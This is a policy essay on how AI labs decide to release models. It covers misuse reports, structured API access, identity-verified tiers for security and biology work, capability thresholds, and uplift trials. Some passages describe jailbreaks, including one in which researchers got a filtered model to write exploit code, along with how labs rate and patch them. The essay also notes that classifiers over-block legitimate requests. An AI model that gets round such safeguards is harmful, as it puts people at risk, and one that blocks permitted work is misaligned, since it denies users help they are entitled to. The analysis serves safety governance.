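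Propaganda that reaches a wide audience may not persuade it. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda, but treats its influence on public opinion as an open question. The Breakout Scale measures exposure, so a high rating does not show whether opinions changed.

### What the companies miss

These companies see an operation while the people behind it are still writing, which is earlier than a social media site would notice it. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens after the material is published, and that it depends on public sources and other companies to find out.

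The misuse that AI companies detect comes mostly from careless operators. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but named their institutions and job titles in their chats. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A scam worker in Cambodia gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Operators who don't reveal such details, or who run a downloaded model on their own machines, leave much less evidence.

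The published cases are also not representative of the misuse that companies find. Anthropic chose notable and novel ones and wrote that they are not typical. So the reports establish, often in detail, that all four predicted misuses happen, but nobody can work out from them how common misuse is or how much harm it does in total. Clark's judgement that the effects were small is plausible for propaganda up to 2024, but for fraud and phishing it was never well supported, and by 2026 it looks too optimistic.

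### Whether a forecast can justify a restriction

A lab cannot recall released weights, so any decision to withhold them has to come before the harm and rest on some kind of prediction. Even if Clark is right that forecasters are bad at predicting when harm will occur and how severe it will be, it does not follow that a lab should wait until people are harmed.

If a lab sees a 5% chance that its model will lead to $200 million of fraud, and thinks a year's delay would prevent half of it, the expected saving from the delay is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $5 million. The delay is then worthwhile if it costs society less than that, even though the fraud will probably never happen. But if the lab has overestimated both the chance and the loss by a factor of ten, the expected saving is only $50,000. Clark's objection is in effect that errors of this size are normal. People who favour precaution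 reply that labs can also underestimate the risk, and that underestimating a catastrophe does far more harm than delaying a useful product.

Clark conceded that if models kept improving as expected, "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary, and asked whether anyone had properly weighed their downsides. His warning about powers that governments never return applies better to laws than to a lab's own choices, such as OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, which it reversed within nine months. Clark returned to the problem in a later essay in *Import AI 410*, "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", about people who enter AI policy because they believe that badly managed AI could end the world.

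Another reply is that a warning can prevent the harm it describes. If platforms hear that fake accounts are coming and improve their defences, few fakes succeed and the forecast looks wrong. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic broke up several operations before they had an audience, so the operations' low ratings partly reflect Anthropic's precautions. A warning can also encourage misuse, as OpenAI's researchers suspected theirs had in 2019.

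This reply can excuse any forecast, because even the absence of harm can be credited to the warning. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, someone has to identify the defence that stopped the harm, or compare places with and without it. Nobody has done either for GPT-2.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

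The dilemma, which people often cite as a reason to act early, supports Clark just as much, because it starts from the fact that early forecasts are poor. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct later. By that standard, OpenAI's staged release in 2019 was reasonable whether or not its forecast was good, because at each step OpenAI kept the option of releasing more.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* draws a different lesson from the same episode. OpenAI had treated GPT-2 more cautiously than its capabilities warranted, as practice for a sudden leap to far more capable AI. It now expects progress to be more continuous, so that developers learn how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one. This works only if each system's harms are small enough to learn from, which developers still have to forecast.

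### Harms that need no attacker

Other critics accept that misuse is real but think it gets too much attention. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known account of the harm language models can do to people even when used as intended. A model trained on vast amounts of web text picks up the prejudices in that text and overrepresents the views of those who write most online.

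Bender and colleagues used GPT-2 as an example of a model whose training data favoured some people's views before any propagandist used it. OpenAI had selected the training pages from links on Reddit, keeping those that had earned at least three points from other users as a sign of quality. Bender and colleagues cited a survey in which 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. They also worried about the energy that training uses and about misuse by extremists, who could generate text with such models.

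OpenAI's record partly supports this criticism. All four dangers on its 2019 list involved a malicious user, although one of its four research partners studied bias. OpenAI first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and it later admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. By June 2022 it was advising developers to document known weaknesses such as bias.

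Only some work on misuse takes effort away from such problems. The classifiers OpenAI built to catch customers generating hate speech also helped it clean the training data for later models. A study of how states might run propaganda campaigns has no such benefit, and its researchers could have worked on bias instead.

The two kinds of harm also call for different release decisions. Withholding a model protects people from its biases only until the developer releases it, unless someone reduces those biases in the meantime. But a lab can test a finished model for bias before release without guessing what an attacker will do or when.

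## Controlled access in place of publication

With GPT-2, OpenAI had to choose between publishing the weights and withholding them. For its next model, GPT-3, it kept the weights but offered customers access through an API on 11 June 2020. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had listed a central service of this kind as one alternative to openness. A lab with such a service can decide who may use a model and for what, as well as whether to publish it.

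### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI later told the NTIA, an American government agency, that GPT-3 was much more capable than any previous language model on every benchmark, so the company again had to decide how to release its model. At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations except big companies could have run a model as large as GPT-3, so a hosted copy would be useful to more people than a download. Finally, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

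In 2019 OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of four specific misuses. Now it argued that it could not predict every misuse, and gave this as a reason to choose a form of release it could change later.

OpenAI's reviewers considered who would use each customer's application, how risky it was, and how the customer would deal with misuse. They worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and preferred ones with a narrow topic or a person checking the output.

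*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a builder who uses GPT-3 to make a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The builder's program puts each user's question at the end of a short script of sample questions and answers. In one sample, someone asks about an American election and the bot declines because it only does mathematics. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it will probably decline similar questions. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could also read the prompts, and so could in theory notice if the builder quietly turned the bot into a general one.

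### What the developer controls

A developer that hosts a model can intervene at several points:

1. It decides who gets an account, and can ask for proof of identity first.
2. It checks requests and answers. Anthropic does this partly with classifiers, small AI systems that look for dangerous content. If they flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers it and Anthropic tells the user.
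3. It limits how much each customer can send, which slows down spammers and anyone who collects answers to train a copy.
4. It keeps records. For its Mythos models, Anthropic stores data for 30 days by default, so that it can monitor for misuse.
5. It can change its rules and filters for every user at once.
6. It can close an account or switch the model off.

In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the models three days after their release, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards, and that the ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to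 use the technique that had alarmed the government. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

If Anthropic had published the weights, people would have kept running their copies during the suspension, and the new classifier would have protected only those who chose to install it. But hosting gives a lab this control only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

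### Shevlane's case for structured access

Shevlane calls this kind of release "structured access". A model is both information, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information private. Some laboratories already work this way with DNA, printing sequences to order but screening each order in case the customer wants to make a weapon.

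Withholding part of the information is a much cruder method than controlled access. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Only people who found a substitute for that code online could use the model, and they could use it without restriction. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. GPT-2's staged release had the same fault, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

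Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit what people do with the model. A developer who does not want a model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the model to get around those limits. Without them, a user could retrain the model on medical text and restore its ability to diagnose.

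Developers can attempt both on a user's own machine. Researchers have proposed encrypting the model's weights, or making the model so sensitive that any change to its weights ruins it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle compared with hosting, though it may be the only option for a self-driving car, which can't count on an internet connection.

### The gradient from closed to open

There are several forms of release between a secret model and a fully public one. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, arranged them in six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The paper's examples date from 2018 to 2022, but the levels still apply.

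| Level | What outsiders get | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | The unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | Anthropic's Mythos models, first for a few partners, then for about 150 more organisations, now for vetted applicants |
| Hosted | A website or app | Claude Fable 5.2, for subscribers |
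| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | DeepSeek's main models |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | Apertus 1.5 |

A more open release makes a model easier for outsiders to study but harder for its developer to control. Between fully open and fully closed release, the developer can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people. Limiting access to selected people works poorly when they can download the model, because a recipient can pass the file on.

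Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released fairly openly, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. This could reflect caution about stronger models, or it could reflect who could afford to build them.

The levels describe ways of offering a model, and a lab can offer the same model in more than one way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and Mythos is for vetted organisations working in security and biology. Anthropic had to decide which abilities to give to which people, rather than whether the model as a whole was safe to release.

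### Releasing first and correcting later

Suppose a gang uses a model to cheat people out of $1 million a month. If the developer hosts the model and closes the gang's accounts after two months, the gang has taken $2 million. If the developer has published the weights, the gang can continue until the police or the banks stop it. A developer that hosts its model therefore does not need to predict this fraud before release, provided it would notice in time and the gang could not switch to an equally good model.

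GPT-3 fit this reasoning, since OpenAI could revise its rules as it found misuses it had not expected. In 2022, OpenAI concluded that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deploying its models than it could have from research alone.

If a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, closing the user's account afterward is too late, because the user already has the explanation. A lab that hosts its model still has to forecast dangers of this kind and block them in advance, and blocking them also affects many people who mean no harm. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development because of their potential dual use. Hosting also does little against misuse that looks innocent, such as the dating apps whose instructions to Claude resembled ordinary roleplay.

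Controlled access reduces the number of misuses a developer has to foresee. It helps least with rare, severe misuses, which are also the hardest to forecast.

### What outside researchers lose

A scientist who has only API access to a model cannot examine its weights or be sure of repeating an experiment later. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its security models, from its API on 1 February 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to use the API to check earlier results from the model. Access was also limited from the start. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and admitted a "very limited number", giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

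Shevlane proposes building better access for research. A scientist could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. It remains unclear how much of the model they could see without learning enough to copy it.

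*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also says structured access could let academics study industry's models, but warns that it could entrench inequalities between research groups. It recommends standard rules for granting access, perhaps set in the United States by the NAIRR, a public programme that gives researchers computing resources. Without common rules, each company decides who is eligible. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* invites academic labs at American universities to apply for the company's biology model through a special plan, so equally good university labs in other countries would need another route.

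These replies work best for research that the developer is happy to host. They are weaker for a study that might embarrass the developer, which can refuse to run the analysis or end the access. Researchers who can download the weights do not depend on the developer in this way.

### The developer as its own judge

A lab that controls access to its model writes the rules, decides who has broken them, and hears any complaint. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its security programme "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. When an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, the company's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

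Shevlane accepts that structured access concentrates power in developers, but replies that governments could regulate it. Just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, they could tell developers which capabilities to offer to whom, or require them to give outside researchers access.

Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it but gains no say over how others use it. And some tools mostly help those who are already powerful. For example, if anyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee with a copy of workplace surveillance software could not use it to monitor the boss.

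The handcuffs argument is persuasive for surveillance but less so for a general model that can write code or translate documents, where a small company gains real independence from having its own copy. Governments have begun to take part in regulation, though so far this is mainly the US government. American officials tested Fable 5's safeguards, and they help Anthropic review applications for its most sensitive security tier. The June suspension showed that they can also overrule the company. That power is a check on Anthropic's judgement, but it did not give users in other countries, such as Brazil, any more say when they lost access that month.

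### Safety and revenue

Critics can also point out that a company interested only in money would choose hosting too. Hosting keeps competitors as well as criminals from copying the model, and customers have to keep paying. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for the API, and in September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Shevlane acknowledges that the arrangement was partly commercial.

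The GPT-3 decision cannot show how much safety mattered, because both motives led to the same choice. Choices that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many more harmless requests than those at any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate paying users. OpenAI tells organisations that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee entry to its security programme.

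A company still earns more from a heavily filtered model than from one it keeps in the lab, so it has a financial reason to believe that its filters are good enough. This motive deserves the most suspicion when a developer decides that hosting a dangerous model makes it safe to sell.

### Getting round the filters

Users can sometimes word a request so that the filters miss it, a trick known as a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. It sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. Minor ones unlock requests that the filters block only as a precaution, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a range of harmful behaviours.

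By this scale, Anthropic judged the jailbreak behind the June suspension to be minor. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and these models found the same flaws, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by using Fable. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable with other models is a sensible way to test it.

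Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

An imperfect filter can still be useful because it makes misuse slower and more expensive, and the developer can fix it for everyone each time someone finds a way around it. But these fixes can also make the filter flag more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier does during ordinary coding and debugging. This inconveniences security professionals most, because a tester hired by a bank to break into its systems types much the same requests as a thief.

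### Access by identity and profession

If a developer cannot tell from a request whether it comes from a security tester or a criminal, it can check who the user is. Both OpenAI and Anthropic built their 2026 security programmes on this idea. OpenAI launched its programme, Daybreak, in May and added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* expanded from one level of access to three in October.

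| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | What applicants must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on models such as GPT-6 Sol | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key; for organisations, details of their security work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber | Details of their security capabilities and plans; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
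| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of reported flaws | Photo ID and a description of the work; organisations also give their registration number and confirm their account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing code that exploits flaws | Professional evidence, background checks and stricter account security |
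| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Proof that they may test such systems, and a list of what they cannot do with Red Team Access |

OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes a government ID and the kind of customer screening that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The physical key then protects the account, because otherwise anyone who stole a verified researcher's password would get the researcher's privileges.

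Anthropic asks for the most detailed professional evidence at the Red Team level, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference.

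Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference at all three levels, and normally requires customers to let it keep their data. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has permission to test. By default, neither company lets approved users pass their access on to their own customers.

Biology has similar programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to prove their identity and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to watch for misuse by insiders. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists through a separate verification programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams can apply for adjusted safeguards if the general model's filters hinder their legitimate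 work.

These checks establish who people are, which is only a rough guide to what they will do, and OpenAI does not expect them to prevent all misuse. OpenAI also had to remove some people from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. The restrictions also exclude some honest people, because Daybreak is not available in every region and independent researchers, however skilled, cannot apply for either company's higher tiers.

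Verification probably works best against people who would not risk attaching their real name to a crime. It is less effective against a state, which could register a company, employ certified testers and wait a year before applying. To catch such an applicant, the developer would have to rely on its records of how the testers used the model after approval.

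## Capability tests and thresholds as the basis for release

Controlled access helps least against rare, severe misuse, so the leading labs try to find out before release whether a model could help anyone cause such harm. They run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous task or help a person do it. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability they wrote down in advance. If a model reaches that level, they promise to strengthen safeguards or not release it.

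### From a named harm to a decision

Suppose a lab worries that a small group with little scientific training will use its model to make a known biological weapon. It would reason roughly as follows:

1. It names the harm, for example an attack that kills thousands of people.
2. It works out what the group lacks. The facts may already be in textbooks, in which case the group may mainly need an expert who can explain why an experiment keeps failing.
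3. It sets a threshold, such as giving beginners much more help with that work than their other tools would. Researchers call this extra help "uplift".
4. It tests the model and tries hard to draw the ability out.
5. It leaves a margin for error, because testers miss things and models improve between tests.
6. If the model is over the threshold or too close to it, the lab adds safeguards and tests those too, or keeps the model back.

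Drawing out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation, takes work. A model that refuses every question about weapons will fail a test of weapons knowledge even if it could answer the questions, and attackers may get round the refusals. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning the model, since outsiders could do so. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

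Labs have found it hard to say how large the margin should be. Anthropic's early policy specified a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company replaced both figures with general requirements in 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company if a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. The company can adjust these thresholds if progress speeds up.

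### The 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early account of this method. Its 21 authors included Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe and other staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper starts from the observation that new models often have abilities their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so a lab cannot judge a model by what it meant to build.

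"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, proposed that developers assess whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to do so without being told to. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and the ability to build other AI systems. It defined extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to society.

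Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves. Under this rule, a lab does not have to predict whether a capable criminal will try to use the model, which is the kind of prediction OpenAI had to make about GPT-2. However, the lab may end up with heavy safeguards against attackers who do not exist.

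Shevlane and colleagues also wanted labs to start testing before a model was finished. Ahead of a large training run, developers would test smaller models and try to forecast the results for the big one. If the results were worrying, they could delay the run, change the training method or build a weaker model. Outside researchers and independent auditors would test models as well, though Shevlane and colleagues admitted that few such auditors existed.

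Companies adopted the approach quickly. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had introduced the idea of such policies, later counted twelve developers that had one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Three frameworks compared

The three best-known policies share a structure but differ in where they draw the lines.

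| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Lower biological threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "Tracked": help for groups with low to medium resources creates a material risk of significant harm |
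| Higher biological threshold | The model can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people | "Critical": help for the same groups adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Other areas | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
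| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish mainly between known and novel weapons, while Google DeepMind distinguishes between amounts of harm. The wording matters because a model might help beginners a lot with a known weapon but be useless to an expert designing a new one.

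All three companies measure at least some uplift against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best models of 2023. If a lab compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look small, as the last step did for GPT-2, while the total danger kept growing. All three companies can still consider what rival models already offer when they choose safeguards.

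A model at OpenAI's "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it fully releases a model at a critical level.

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic weakened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still commits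 to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong protections and it does not.

OpenAI also loosened its rules. Before April 2025, it said it would not release a model that presented more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its new framework allows the release of models rated "High" if they have suitable safeguards. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards, but it must say so publicly, judge that overall risk has not meaningfully risen, and stay more protective than the rival.

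Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is plausible, since a pause by one lab might achieve little. But a promise made in advance is most useful when the company would rather break it, and a company facing competition can usually cite a rival as a reason to do so. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report behind any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with other developers plays a major role.

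Otherwise, company executives make the final decision. OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can reject them and are overseen by a board committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an independent commentary, calls that company's governance section thin and finds little external accountability. It can be hard for outsiders even to establish who does the safety work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

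OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that METR and three other organisations will work inside the company to assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI would still make its own decisions, though the findings could inform them.

Most of the misuses that OpenAI feared in 2019 fall outside these systems. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles political manipulation through usage rules and account investigations. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory.

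### What developers must publish

Labs report their tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. They began doing this voluntarily, and lawmakers have since built on the practice. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

| Rule | What the developer makes public | What it gives to officials |
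|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk; a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from using models internally |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | A similar framework and similar reports | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
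| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework, and a report on each model before it goes on the market |

California's fullest duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* states that OpenAI has committed under the European rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

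These rules mostly require a developer to write and explain its own thresholds. None of them sets the level of ability at which a company must withhold a model. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which makes promises more credible but gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep documents for legal compliance separate from their main safety policies.

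The law has nevertheless widened the range of risks OpenAI covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which is close to an area the company had dropped from its own framework a year earlier.

### Three ways to test for help with biology

Cybersecurity test results have since led Anthropic to hold back a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, but biology is a clearer example of how different kinds of test can give conflicting results. Labs use three main kinds.

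The cheapest tests ask the model questions about subjects such as virology or laboratory methods. The lab compares the model's score with those of experts and can repeat the test on every new version. OpenAI calls such automated tests "scalable evaluations" and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. A high score shows that the model has knowledge, but a person may still fail to turn that knowledge into a working experiment.

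In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and question the model at length. They can catch problems that a marking scheme misses, such as a fatal mistake in an otherwise plausible plan. Their conclusions depend on which specialists take part and how long they spend testing.

Uplift trials come closest to measuring what a capability threshold describes. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare how well the two groups do. These trials are slow and expensive. Researchers cannot safely ask participants to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need similar skills.

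Two trials published in February 2026 gave different impressions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer, some with language models and some with only internet access. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In one coding task involving DNA fragments, novices averaged 0.78 with a model and 0.17 without. Novices with a model often came close to human experts or beat them. The one exception was a test of long-form virology, where the group without a model scored 0.58 and the group with one scored 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

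*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) compared two groups of novices, 153 people in total, working in a real laboratory. One group had help from mid-2025 models and the other did not. The groups had similarly little previous experience, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30. They had done a little pipetting and almost no cell culture. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

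Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and a beginner may not notice the mistake they should be asking the model about. So the results are compatible, and question-based tests probably overstated how much 2025 models could help a beginner in the lab.

A trial can find no significant difference even if the models helped. Suppose each group had 76 people and half of those without a model completed a task. The model would then have to raise the success rate by about 23 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily miss a smaller improvement, which could still matter if many people tried the task.

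The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. The models it tested were more than half a year old when Hong and colleagues published, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations since. Newer models may be better at spotting what a beginner has done wrong. The result is a reason to doubt that high scores alone prove danger, and a baseline for repeating the experiment. A lab that cited it as evidence that its latest model is safe would itself be forecasting that the newer model helps no more than the old ones did.

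### Anthropic's judgements, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, well before either trial appeared. The model's *System card* covers all three kinds of test: knowledge questions and virology tasks, sessions with expert red-teamers, and trials of how much the model helped people with plans to acquire biological weapons. Testers also checked whether the model could get past companies' screening of DNA orders.

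The results did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training, but Anthropic could not rule it out. It still applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released the model. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security for the weights.

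Anthropic's caution was justified, provided the classifiers did not block too much useful work, because it could relax unnecessary classifiers later but nobody could undo an attack. Hong and colleagues' result might suggest that the caution was unnecessary, but Anthropic had to decide without that result.

By 2026 Anthropic was no longer in doubt about the lower threshold, CB-1. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts who could develop a new weapon.

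Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic again concluded that its model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. This is a sensible way to use old results, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too.

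Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes long reviews of system cards, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. He agrees, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic had also reworded the higher threshold in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. A model now meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Such changes can be improvements, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare a verdict from September with one from before May.

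In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August so that Fable 5 blocks about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still blocks requests in areas such as virology and toxicology.

### What tests can miss

Capability tests can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with different prompts, better tools or more time. A lab that calls a model safe because it failed these tests is therefore assuming that no user will later find a method that works.

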